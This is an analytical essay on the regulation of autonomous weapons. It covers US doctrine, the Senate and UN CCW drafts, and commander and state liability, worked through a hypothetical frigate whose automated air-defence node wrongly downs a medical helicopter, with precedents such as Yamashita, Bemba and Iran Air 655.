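The revised American targeting doctrine states, according to NDTV, that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". Phalanx selects and strikes targets on its own in automatic mode, so the statement can be true only if Phalanx's software does not count as AI. A standard for human control should depend on what the machine does, as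 the 2023 directive's does, because a weapon can shoot down the wrong aircraft whether it runs on fixed rules or a learned classifier.

### What the Senate would add

Some members of Congress want to write human control into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a framework that the Senate Armed Services Committee included in its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and tries to make it more specific. Operators must be able to supervise a weapon and to intervene or end its operation. Fail-safe mechanisms must enable manual control, and the system must record the data and logic it used to select targets. The committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

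When there is no veto window, a person can intervene only between engagements, so the rule on intervention has the same weakness as the Pentagon's definition of supervision. The rule on records would help more, because an inquiry into a half-second decision that no human witnessed has little other evidence. The committee would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The near-miss reports could show for the first time how often human supervisors stop a mistaken shot.

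The Senate draft relies heavily on the Pentagon's operational test office to check that weapons work as expected, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds. The corresponding House committee approved a less detailed text on 5 June, which would require the Pentagon to update its directive but let it decide most of the specifics. Liang wrote that summer that the Senate framework's passage was uncertain. The framework would bind the Pentagon only if both chambers kept it in a bill that became law.

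### Britain, Australia, China and Russia

Other governments have set out their positions in talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. A group of government experts spent three years drafting possible rules on autonomous weapons and finished in September 2026.

Russia gave the clearest statement of the four. At a meeting that month to prepare for the November conference, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate said that existing law fully applies to weapons that use AI and that Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Russia accepts that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but wants each state to choose the forms and methods of that control. A node with no veto window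 would meet that standard whenever its own government considered the control sufficient.

China welcomed the experts' report and supported continuing to develop rules by consensus within the Convention. Its delegate did not mention human control. Britain also welcomed the report and wanted future work to be based on the law of war and to draw on legal, military and technical expertise. Neither statement would help an officer decide how closely to supervise a fast node.

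Britain and Australia had commented on the draft a few days earlier, in a session recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Britain wanted the text to be legally and operationally sound and thought it sensibly addressed the points states had raised. Australia called it a firm basis for consensus and promised further comments on the role of the human in an informal session. Both countries were therefore ready to accept a common text on human control. They differ from Russia more in their attitude to new rules than in any stated requirement for fast weapons.

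Austria's delegate told the preparatory meeting that humans must always remain in control of autonomous weapons, which sounds much stricter than the American requirement. If humans must control every engagement, Austria's requirement rules out Trophy, because no crew can control an interception that takes a fraction of a second. If deciding when to turn the system on and where it may fire counts as control, Trophy is allowed, and Austria's requirement is closer to the American one than it sounds.

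### The December draft

The experts worked from a draft that their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised between sessions. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, states should limit what types of target a weapon can engage by itself, for how long, over what area and how many times. They should also prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention.

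The frigate's captain had set all four limits, and the node never altered them. The limits would have capped the damage if the fault had continued unnoticed, but they could not prevent the first wrong shot.

The draft also recommended that people be able to deactivate a weapon "in a timely manner and/or" that it contain a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. The "or" allows a missile that nobody can contact after launch, as long as it can shut itself down. It also allows a node with an off switch and no automatic safeguard, even though nobody could use the switch in time to stop an engagement that lasts half a second. A better rule would require an automatic safeguard wherever people cannot act in time, with the manual switch as an addition.

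Two other provisions addressed the frigate's fault more directly. One called for states to review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. The other prohibited using weapons if their effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. The eight interceptors limited the node's effects, but after the update nobody aboard could correctly anticipate those effects. A captain who does not know about a fault will believe the weapon meets this condition, so the prohibition works only if somebody finds the fault first.

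### What changed by September

The group adopted its final report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what states removed and blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening widely supported provisions. The chair's explanations during the final week provide the remaining details.

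| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an autonomous weapon | A system that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention | Also a matter of capability, whatever the system's main purpose |
| Law that the text covers | International law, "in particular IHL" | IHL only |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | No reference |
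| Design and development | States must take the rules into account at both stages | No reference |
| Making and acquiring unlawful weapons | States shall refrain, with narrow exceptions for training and countermeasures | The chair removed the paragraph on 3 September |
| Knowledge of the weapon | Testing and training so that people understand its abilities, limits and effects | People must be able to understand its use and expected effects |

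The table does not show the best-known deletions because the deleted terms were added after the December draft. By July the text required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. Some delegations objected that these terms have no agreed meaning in the law of war. On 3 September the chair was still trying to save them by adding explanations, but the adopted report omits them.

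That loss matters more for fast nodes than for slow ones. An officer who has a minute to check each target can catch some of an unpredictable weapon's mistakes, but if nobody can intervene, the main protection is the commander's knowledge of what the node will do. Traceability would let investigators find out which check had failed, though it would not stop a wrong shot. The remaining requirement, that people be able to understand the weapon's use and effects, addresses some of the same concerns less precisely.

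The order of the words may also have changed. The December draft had "human judgement and control", but in September both the chair and the Turkish delegate spoke of "control and human judgment". If the new order is deliberate, only the judgement has to be human, and an automatic cap or monitor could supply the control. That would accurately describe what is possible in a half-second engagement. But Human Rights Watch reads the report as affirming human control too, and the two readings could lead to very different weapons.

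### A test of capability, and Turkey's reading

The report's description of an autonomous weapon is broad. According to a United Nations transcript of the 4 September session, the chair said for the record that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole description. The group had considered proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function but had not adopted them. On this reading, Aegis is an autonomous weapon because it has an automatic mode, even though crews normally require an operator's permission before it fires, and a state's promise to leave that mode off would not change the classification.

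The chair also explained that a human choice of targets takes a system outside the description only if the people planning or carrying out the attack determined the specific group of targets themselves, for example by identifying a particular formation. Choosing a class of targets and letting the machine pick out individual objects within it is not enough. The Pentagon draws nearly the same line between a particular flight of aircraft and a model of aircraft. But its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon is *intended* to engage, whereas the Geneva description depends on what the system can do. The Geneva test is harder to evade, but it also puts many existing air defences in the same category as new and less predictable weapons.

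Turkey accepted the text only after recording its own interpretation. Its delegate said that the references to control and human judgment create no legal standard beyond existing law and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey also understood the text to allow autonomous functions, including self-protection, within mission parameters that a human had authorised beforehand.

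Turkey is right about the fastest defences, because requiring constant direct control would rule out automatic interception of a rocket fired at a tank from 100 metres. But its reading does not distinguish engagements that leave no time for human control from those that leave plenty. A frigate's crew with three minutes to identify a slow aircraft could rely on the same wording. The statement binds no other government, but it shows that the consensus required little agreement on supervision.

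### What the Red Cross would add

The ICRC supported the July draft as a basis for negotiations but thought it did too little beyond restating existing law. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed two additions. The first would ban developing or using autonomous weapons that a person's presence, proximity or contact can trigger, or whose target profile represents a person. The second would restrict the remaining autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as missiles and warships. Earlier drafts had included a similar restriction, and its removal was one of the ICRC's main complaints.

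Neither ICRC proposal would forbid a node merely because it leaves no time for a veto. Phalanx could still fire at missiles, and Trophy would be allowed because an incoming projectile triggers it, even though it could hurt a soldier standing beside the tank. But the ICRC would ban a gun that automatically fires at approaching soldiers, even if its operator had a minute to stop each burst. Its proposals regulate the choice of target more than the time for supervision. Starting with targets seems better, since a soldier, unlike a missile, may surrender.

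The frigate's rule, as written, would have satisfied both proposals, because the captain meant the node to attack only missiles and military drones. The node mistook something else for one of them. To prevent such errors, the ICRC relied on parts of the July draft it wanted to keep, especially realistic testing and the requirement that a weapon identify targets predictably and reliably. Negotiators removed the explicit references to predictability and reliability in the final talks, so the ICRC lost a safeguard already in the draft and failed to secure the new ones.

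### The November mandate

The Convention's review conference then took up the question in Geneva, meeting from 16 November until early on the 21st. It gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports, so the conference settled on "develop". A mandate to negotiate a protocol would have committed the participants to aim for a treaty, whereas the agreed mandate can end in a declaration that no court could enforce.

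By September, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, including 70 of the Convention's 128 parties. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed opening negotiations, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press story. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups called for a protocol within one year. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported a call for negotiations.

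The United States and Russia opposed binding rules, and Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. Turkey had already said the experts' work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and noted that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and repeated its call to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people.

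Those who wanted less got most, but not all, of what they wanted. The experts now have to produce an instrument, starting from a text in which every party has accepted that compliance with the law requires human judgement. They have not agreed on what a commander must do when that judgement has to be made before the target appears. Russia would leave the answer to each state, and because the Convention works by consensus, any party can block a common answer.

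## When is a commander criminally responsible for a node's unlawful attack?

Governments have not agreed on what a commander must do before switching on a fast node, but courts have rules for when a commander is guilty of a war crime. *Direct liability* covers people's own acts, such as firing on a hospital, ordering the attack or knowingly helping with it. *Command responsibility* covers superiors who fail to prevent or punish crimes by the people under them. The captain of the hypothetical frigate neither fired at the medical helicopter nor told anyone to, so a prosecutor would have to prove either that activating the node was itself a crime or that the captain failed to prevent or punish a subordinate's crime.

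### The elements of command responsibility

Article 87 of Additional Protocol I requires commanders to prevent breaches of the law of war by the people they control, to stop and report any that occur, and to make sure those people know the rules. Article 86 makes superiors liable to punishment if they did not take every feasible measure to stop a subordinate's breach when they knew, or should have concluded from the information they had, that the subordinate was committing it or about to commit it.

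The ICC's *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court*, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), has a similar rule in Article 28. A prosecutor must prove four things about a military commander:

1. The commander had effective control over the forces.
2. Those forces committed a crime that the court can try.
3. The commander knew, or should have known, that they were committing it or about to.
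4. The commander failed to take "all necessary and reasonable measures" to prevent or repress the crime, or to refer it for investigation.

The crime must also have resulted from the commander's failure to exercise proper control. Effective control means a real ability to prevent or punish crimes, so rank alone does not prove it.

Courts differ on the third element. *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (Saxon, 2016) explains that the tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda asked whether a commander "had reason to know". That required information alarming enough to justify further inquiry, and a commander who had received no such warning had no duty to look for one. The ICC's "should have known" standard can cover a commander who was negligent in not finding out. A captain who receives no warning and never asks whether a software update passed its tests would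 probably not be liable under the older standard, but might be under the ICC's.

### From Yamashita to Bemba

The fourth element leaves judges the most discretion, and two cases show how differently they can apply it. General Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines while they massacred civilians in Manila and elsewhere. In December 1945 an American military commission sentenced him to death for failing to control them. The charge did not allege that he had ordered the killings or known about them. The US Supreme Court declined to intervene in *In re Yamashita* (1946), holding that a commander must take the measures within his power to control his troops. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, objecting that American forces had done all they could to wreck Yamashita's communications and then blamed him for losing control.

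Lawyers still dispute what the case established. Some read it as imposing liability without knowledge. Others point out that the crimes were so widespread that the commission may have inferred that he knew. On the first reading, a captain would be guilty of almost anything a node did, even if an enemy had jammed the order to stop it.

The ICC's leading case, by contrast, ended in acquittal. Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician with his own militia, sent troops into the Central African Republic in October 2002. Over the next four and a half months they murdered, raped and looted. A trial chamber convicted him in 2016 as their commander and sentenced him to 18 years. According to the ICC's *Summary of the Appeal Judgment* (2018), the appeals chamber overturned the conviction by three votes to two.

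The majority of the ICC appeals chamber (2018) accepted that Bemba had taken some measures, including inquiries, and found that the trial judges had assessed them badly. It held that a commander need not take every conceivable measure. Commanders may weigh benefits against drawbacks, consider the effect on operations, and choose the least disruptive measure that can reasonably be expected to work. Judges must not reason from hindsight. They must identify a specific measure that was available and that a reasonably diligent commander would have taken, and can't just compare a list of crimes with a list of things the commander might have done.

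The majority also held that poor results do not by themselves prove that a commander's measures were inadequate. The trial chamber had suggested that Bemba could have moved his troops away from civilians, but the charges gave him no notice of that allegation. The majority found that only one murder, the rapes of 20 people and five acts of pillaging fell within the charges, and that measures too weak to stop a long wave of crimes might still have been adequate for those fewer crimes.

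The two dissenting judges would have upheld the conviction. They thought Bemba had extensive power over his troops but made only limited use of it, and noted that he could not point to any investigation he had tried and found impossible. ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* includes the criticism that the majority set the bar "quite low" for a treaty that requires "all" necessary measures. A reader's comment on the ICC Forum defends the ruling as fairer to commanders far from their troops.

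Distance would seldom excuse a ship's captain, who works a few steps from the node's console. The rest of the *Bemba* reasoning applies well. A captain who learned that the transponder check had failed would not have to shut down the ship's defences during a missile threat. The least disruptive measure likely to work would be to require an officer's approval for slow tracks while leaving automatic fire on for fast ones. But a prosecutor would have to name that measure in the charges, rather than list every known override, and show that a diligent captain would have taken it.

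### Why a node does not count as a subordinate

Command responsibility requires a subordinate who has committed a crime. A crime requires a mental state as well as an act, and a node has no intentions, so when it destroys a protected aircraft there may be no crime for the captain to have prevented. Nobody can punish a node either. Heller reports that nearly all scholars, for and against autonomous weapons, agree that command responsibility does not cover machines. It still applies to human subordinates. If a watch officer deliberately aimed the node at a hospital ship and the captain found out and did nothing, the captain would be liable.

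Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias, whom Heller names as the exceptions, would extend the doctrine to machines. Much of it would transfer easily. A captain can switch a node off, narrow its sector or disconnect its launchers, which is more control than most officers have over a frightened sailor. Repairing the node and reporting the fault could replace punishment. The reason for the doctrine might transfer too. Judge Chile Eboe-Osuji, one of the *Bemba* majority, based Article 28 on endangerment in a separate opinion (ICC 2018). If commanders must answer for their forces because armed forces are dangerous, the same reasoning seems to apply to armed machines.

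The analogy fails because it requires a crime by the subordinate. A sailor who honestly mistook the helicopter for a drone and fired would have committed no war crime, so the captain could not be liable for failing to prevent one. If the law treated the node exactly like that sailor, the captain would again escape liability, and the analogy would make no difference. If the law instead ignored the node's lack of intent, the captain would be liable for a machine's mistake but not for the same mistake by a person.

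Legislators might choose that harsher rule because the captain replaced someone who could be tried with something that can't, but they would have to enact it. The Rome Statute forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy, and defence lawyers would argue that judges shouldn't extend Article 28 that way either.

### Charging the captain for switching the node on

The alternative is to treat the node as a weapon and ask what the captain had in mind when activating it. Criminal lawyers distinguish several states of mind. A captain who wants the node to destroy medical aircraft acts with *intent*. One who doesn't want this but is practically certain it will happen acts with *awareness of near certainty*. One who knows of a serious risk and goes ahead without justification is *reckless*. One who fails to notice a risk that a careful officer would have noticed is only *negligent*.

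Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, a crime normally requires intent and knowledge. A person intends a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events", which covers near certainty. In the ICC's first conviction, of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, the judges held that recklessness is not enough. The Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals required less and, by Saxon's account, could convict someone who was aware of a "substantial likelihood" that a crime would follow.

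The difference comes largely from the legal texts. The older tribunals' statutes had no general definition of the mental element, so judges drew it from customary law and the wording of each crime. Additional Protocol I, for example, makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully". The Yugoslavia tribunal's judges read "wilfully" as including recklessness when they tried Stanislav Galić, a general whose troops shelled and sniped at Sarajevo. The states that negotiated the Rome Statute wrote the stricter definition into the treaty, and its war crimes include "intentionally" directing attacks against medical transport.

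The choice between the two standards can decide whether a commander is convicted for a node's attack. Suppose the frigate's captain knows that the transponder check is broken and that the node will fire at any protected flight. The chance that at least one such flight crosses the sector in two hours is 39 percent. No court has set a percentage, but that looks like a substantial likelihood and falls well short of something that will occur in the ordinary course of events. Over twelve hours, the chance rises to 95 percent, which is close to certainty.

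Courts have yet to settle whether the risks of repeated activations should be assessed together or separately. A captain who activates the faulty node for two hours on each of seven days runs a 39 percent risk of a crossing each day, but the chance of at least one during the week is 97 percent. An ICC prosecutor would want to treat the week as one course of conduct, and the defence would want to treat it as seven separate decisions.

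It would be simpler to charge the captain with committing the crime by means of the node than with *ordering* it. Ordering a crime creates liability only if the recipient of the order commits it. The captain did tell the watch officer to switch the node to automatic, but the watch officer knew nothing about the fault.

Criminal responsibility is clearest when the commander knew the attack would be unlawful. Saxon's example is an officer who sends an autonomous weapon into a crowded district knowing that it can't comply with the law there. Saxon would also hold commanders liable when they clearly fail to consider the targeting rules, and would not accept ignorance of a weapon's abilities as an excuse. That rule is sound for training and promotion but doubtful as criminal law, at least at the ICC, because an officer who never thought about a danger was not aware of it. Under Article 32, even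 an unreasonable mistake of fact excludes guilt if it means the accused lacked the required state of mind.

In the 2003 Iraq war, an American Patriot crew trusted the label their computer gave a British aircraft and killed its two airmen. Brian Burridge, who commanded British forces in that war, nevertheless told a conference in 2014 that there is no "accountability gap", because commanders won't take a new weapon's reliability on trust.

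### Is there a gap that only machines create?

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) makes the fullest case that nobody would answer for such a weapon's crimes. It concerns weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control, and it leaves out those that a person can effectively veto. The frigate's node in automatic mode is in practice one of the former, since nobody could have stopped the shot. The argument on criminal law has five steps:

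1. A machine can do what a war criminal does but can't have a guilty mind. International courts try only human beings, and punishment would mean nothing to a machine.
2. The person who deploys it is directly liable only for deploying it with the intention of committing a crime.
3. Command responsibility does not fill the space, because there is no underlying crime, the commander may not foresee the attack, nobody can punish the machine, and its speed may prevent anyone from stopping it.
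4. Until something puts the commander on notice, the weapon can therefore attack unlawfully again and again while nobody is criminally responsible.
5. Deterrence and justice for victims require that a person answer for such acts, so states should ban these weapons.

Heller accepts the first step but considers the second too narrow, because someone who activates a weapon knowing that a war crime is virtually certain is also liable, and under customary law recklessness sometimes suffices. Heller's main objection is that people create the same gap. A soldier who destroys an ambulance, genuinely believing it is an enemy tank, has committed no war crime, even if the belief was grossly negligent. Neither has a drone operator who mistakes mourners at a funeral for fighters. Their commanders are not liable either. Critics would therefore have to show that machines make more of these unpunishable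 mistakes than soldiers do.

Human Rights Watch draws a contrast with soldiers, whom a court can still convict of crimes they commit before their commander has any warning. That is true of deliberate crimes, but a node that misreads a transponder resembles a soldier who makes a mistake, and a court couldn't convict that soldier.

Heller's reply works less well for recklessness. A tribunal that accepts recklessness might convict an officer who sees a slow track, knows that the transponder receiver is dead, has nearly three minutes to radio the aircraft, and fires anyway. The node did something similar when it treated the missing check as a missing code, but nobody was reckless at that moment, and the people who wrote the program years earlier had no particular aircraft in mind. This makes little difference at the ICC, where the reckless officer would probably escape conviction too. But under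 the older tribunals' standard, handing the decision to a machine removes a defendant whom a court could have convicted.

Critics also say that with so many programmers, testers and officers involved, each can blame the others. Heller answers that a court needs only one person with a guilty mind, and that the more people are involved, the more likely it is that one of them knew. In Heller's example, a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones. The officer who activated it did not know about this flaw, but the programmer who tested it did, so a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting. The Yugoslavia tribunal also held, in the case of Naser Orić, that a court can convict a superior even if the prosecutor does not name the individual culprits, as long as it is clear which unit they belonged to.

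That reply assumes that somebody knew. On the frigate, the designers, the certifying office and the technical officer each knew one harmless-looking fact, and a court can't combine their knowledge to establish a single guilty mind.

Human Rights Watch also asks whether one machine's unlawful act puts commanders on notice about others of the same model. For software, it generally should, because nodes running the same version share its faults. Quickly circulating reports of unlawful acts across a fleet would shorten the period in which nobody is responsible.

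### What speed does to guilt

Saxon describes speed as both helping and hindering the case against a commander. A force that can afford autonomous weapons can also record what they do, so a commander will find it harder to claim ignorance afterwards. But a large volume of data doesn't prove that the commander noticed the important part. And once a weapon acts too fast for people to supervise, it may become impossible to prove that the commander had a guilty mind about a particular attack.

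Because most machines, unlike soldiers, can have an off switch, Saxon argues that legal reviews of new weapons should require an override, and that a commander who learns of unlawful attacks and does not use the override should be criminally liable. Saxon concedes that a human override may be useless during a very fast engagement. The commander's duty is to use it as soon as practicable after learning of the attacks.

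For a node with no veto window, the commander's duty to stop an unlawful attack begins after the first wrong shot. If the node makes one wrong engagement a second and a competent crew would need ten seconds to stop it, nobody could fairly be blamed for the first ten. If the commander hesitates until a minute has passed, the node makes another 50. A prosecutor could argue that the commander was responsible for those 50, though a court would first have to decide that ten seconds was a reasonable time. A standing order to disconnect a misbehaving node before investigating it would give the court a standard for judging the delay.

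### Three captains

The outcome of the helicopter case depends on what the captain knew when approving the rule at 13:40. The last column of the table is hypothetical. It shows what command responsibility would add if legislators extended it to nodes and disregarded the nodes' lack of intent.

| What the captain knew | Direct charge at the ICC | Direct charge where a substantial likelihood suffices | Command responsibility, if it covered nodes |
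|---|---|---|---|
| Had reports of the fault | Only if hitting a medical flight was nearly certain | Probably succeeds | Succeeds |
| Had no reports, but should have asked | Fails | Fails | May succeed at the ICC; fails at the older tribunals without a warning |
| Could not have known | Fails | Fails | Fails |

In the first version, the captain reads another ship's report that the update disables the transponder check, but activates the node for slow tracks anyway. An ICC charge could succeed if the captain also knew that a medical helicopter was due to cross the sector at about 15:10, because its destruction was then close to certain. If the captain knew only that such flights pass now and then, the charge would probably fail. If the charge succeeds, the captain is a human subordinate who has committed a crime, so the task group's air-defence commander would also be liable, under command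 responsibility, for seeing the same report and letting the frigate carry on.

In the second version, no report has arrived, but the captain knows that the technical officer installed new software two days earlier and never asks about the tests. This is negligence, so a direct war crime charge fails under either standard. Having a machine matters most in this version, because the ICC could convict the captain if sailors had been committing crimes that the captain should have discovered. A prosecutor might still succeed by proving that the captain deliberately avoided finding out, because Saxon notes that the Yugoslavia tribunal was willing to presume knowledge in such cases when judging superiors. Otherwise, the captain can be punished only under national law, which may treat neglect of duty or negligent killing as an offence, or by the navy, which can remove the captain from command.

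In the third version, which is the case as first told, the captain had no reason to doubt the certified update. The captain may still have breached the duty to take precautions by leaving slow tracks to the node, but is not a war criminal under any of these tests. That changes at 15:12, when the crew learns what the node has hit. The captain then has the same warning as in the first version, and leaving slow tracks on automatic until 16:00 would be a new decision made with knowledge of the fault.

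Geoffrey Corn, a military law scholar whom Saxon discusses, would hold the officer who approved a weapon for service criminally responsible if it fails within its intended use and nobody in the field is at fault. Corn calls this officer the "compliance commander". Saxon would agree only if the officer knew the system was flawed or recklessly approved it without validating its parts. That limit seems right, because otherwise an officer could go to prison for a fault that careful testing had missed. Neither proposal is existing law, but under Saxon's, officers in the office that tested the frigate's update on missile tracks alone might be criminally responsible, though only if they realised that the update could affect other functions.

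### Procedures that a unit could adopt now

Even without new law, armed forces can make it easier to establish what a commander knew. In 2026 The Cove published five draft procedures for targets that an AI system recommends. In its example, an ally's software proposes a strike with 94 percent confidence. An Australian officer has ninety seconds to approve it, and a legal officer has thirty seconds to advise. Published Australian doctrine doesn't yet explain how the law of war applies to such a recommendation, so the officer invents a procedure on the spot.

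| Procedure | What the unit does | Use for a half-second node |
|---|---|---|
| Call and response | The operator reads out the recommendation, confidence score, model and data source, and the commander acknowledges each | At activation, for the model and data source |
| Bias flag | Someone tags the recommendation if an ally supplied the data, its origin is unknown or the model has changed recently | At activation, for any recent update |
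| Second pair of eyes | A second officer must approve strikes above a set level of risk | At activation, for risky classes of target |
| Legal officer's script | The legal officer asks five set questions, including whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI | At activation, for classes of target only |
| After-action review | The unit records the model, confidence, checks and flags for every such strike | Afterwards, as a warning to other units |

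Even in the thirty-second engagement these procedures were written for, five questions leave only six seconds for each question and its answer. None of the questions fits inside half a second, but a crew could go through all but the last before switching a node to automatic. The bias flag would have been the most useful on the frigate, because the software was two days old. A flag only adds paperwork and a later review, so it would not have stopped anything by itself, but it would have given a captain who saw it at 13:40 a reason to ask which tests the technical officer had repeated.

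The Cove bases its proposals partly on Articles 86 and 87 and writes of "command responsibility" for AI recommendations, using the term in its everyday military sense. In criminal law, an officer who approves a strike is directly liable for it, regardless of who or what suggested the target.

The procedures would still matter in court because, after *Bemba*, a prosecutor has to point to a specific measure that a diligent commander would have taken, and a written procedure that other units follow is good evidence of one. They would also remove an incentive to avoid asking about faults. As the law stands, a captain who asks about an update, hears that it is faulty and activates the node anyway is at greater risk of conviction than one who never asks. If the crew must read out the flag before every activation, the captain can't reduce that risk by not asking.

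## If no individual is guilty, who answers for the harm?

If the captain of the hypothetical frigate had no reason to doubt the software update, a criminal court would probably not convict anyone for destroying the medical helicopter. The victims' families might still receive compensation, because a state can be responsible under international law for a wrongful act even when no individual committed a crime.

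### When a state has to repair the harm

*Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), drafted by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, is the standard statement of the rules on state responsibility. A state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations, even if nobody proves that an individual committed a crime.

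A warship's conduct is simple to attribute to a state because a navy is an organ of its state. Whatever its members do in that capacity counts as the state's act, even if they exceed their authority or disobey orders. This remains true when a machine launches the weapon. A state can act only through people, but their failures to act count too. On the frigate, the crew's earlier decisions and the skipped tests are the state's conduct, even though nobody acted during the half second before launch.

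The International Law Commission also treats a state as a single legal person, however many ministries and offices it has. A claim against the state can rely on everything the frigate's test office, technical officer and air-defence commander each knew, even though a criminal court can't combine their knowledge into one guilty mind.

Proving a breach is harder, because the role of fault depends on the obligation. Genocide requires intent, for example, while a state that promises to enact a law breaks its promise simply by not enacting it. The duty to verify a target falls in between, since it requires a force to do everything feasible. A navy that had done so and still hit the helicopter would not have breached that duty, but the frigate's navy could hardly argue this after letting the node fire at slow aircraft without approval. Protocol I separately requires forces to respect medical aircraft,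 and a tribunal might allow less room for honest mistakes under that rule.

The government might plead *force majeure*, an unforeseen event beyond its control that made it materially impossible to comply. That defence fails if the state helped to cause the event or accepted the risk of it (International Law Commission, 2001), and this navy installed the faulty software itself. Self-defence would not help either, since it does not excuse breaches of the law of war.

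A state responsible for a breach owes full reparation. This can mean restoring the earlier situation, paying compensation, or giving *satisfaction*, such as an apology or an acknowledgement of the breach. The state must also stop any continuing breach and, if circumstances require, guarantee that it won't happen again. For a software fault, this could mean removing the faulty version from every ship, which might save more lives than compensation would.

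The rules mainly let states make claims against other states, and they leave open whether victims can claim for themselves. Zigane (2026), in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, argues that any state may demand an end to serious violations, because the basic rules of the law of war protect interests that all states share. Zigane concedes that alliances and the arms trade make governments reluctant to act. Victims may therefore get nothing if their government wants to avoid a dispute.

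Attribution is also harder when a state supplies a node to an armed group. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, asks whether the state had effective control of the operation in which the violation happened. The Yugoslavia tribunal required only overall control, such as helping to plan the group's operations. Zigane prefers the tribunal's test because opaque software makes specific instructions hard to prove. That is a good reason to change the law, but the ICJ expressly declined in 2007 to use the looser test for state responsibility.

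### What happened after Iran Air 655

The *Vincennes* case shows that a claim against a state can end in a settlement, without a ruling on whether the state broke the law. The International Court of Justice's *Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988* records that Iran sued the United States in May 1989, alleging breaches of two civil aviation treaties. The United States objected that the court had no jurisdiction. The court set a hearing on that objection for September 1994, but the two governments asked to postpone it, and in February 1996 they announced that they had settled.

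Under the International Court of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, the United States agreed to pay $131.8 million. Only $61.8 million of this was for the heirs of the 248 Iranian victims, an average of about $249,000 per victim. The other $70 million was part of a wider deal, as the title of the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Partial Award Containing Settlement Agreements on the Iranian Bank Claims* (1996) indicates. The total included money that had been held in disputed bank accounts (Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, 1996).

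The United States expressed "deep regret" but admitted no breach, and the agreement states that it is not a legal precedent. The families' money came more than seven and a half years after the shoot-down, without any finding about who was responsible.

Some of the families had meanwhile sued in California. They accused the US government of operating the *Vincennes* negligently and several companies of designing Aegis defectively. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of both claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992).

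Nobody can sue the US government without its consent. A federal statute gives that consent for many negligence claims but excludes those arising from combat "during time of war". Congress had not declared war on Iran, but the judges held that repeated fighting between the two navies was enough for the exclusion to apply. The result would have been the same whether the crew had been careful, had been negligent, or had shot down the airliner deliberately.

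The Ninth Circuit gave three reasons for the exclusion. Congress did not want sailors to worry about lawsuits in battle. War harms so many innocent people that it would make little sense to compensate only those hurt by negligence. And few Americans would want to punish service members for trying to save their own lives.

The point about hesitation is much weaker for a control node, because officials test its software in an office months before a battle. They have time to worry about lawsuits, and the worry might make them more careful. The point about other victims is harder to answer, since a family bombed in a lawful attack has suffered just as much as one whose aircraft was shot down by a careless crew.

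*Koohi* settled only what American courts would do. A state can't use its own law to escape a duty under international law, so Iran's case at the ICJ continued after the families had lost.

### Can victims sue the maker?

Companies don't share the government's immunity, but the Ninth Circuit found that federal law displaced the claims against the makers of Aegis too. It reasoned that neither the military nor its suppliers owe a duty of reasonable care to the people at whom authorised force is directed. That reasoning fits airline passengers poorly, because the law of war requires militaries to take precautions to protect civilians. The court gave weight to the airliner's departure from a joint civilian and military airport, its route near a combat zone and its failure to identify itself to the ship.

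American makers have a second defence, established in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash, and his father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward, but the Marines' contract required it to open outward. The Supreme Court held that a supplier is protected from such claims if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government didn't.

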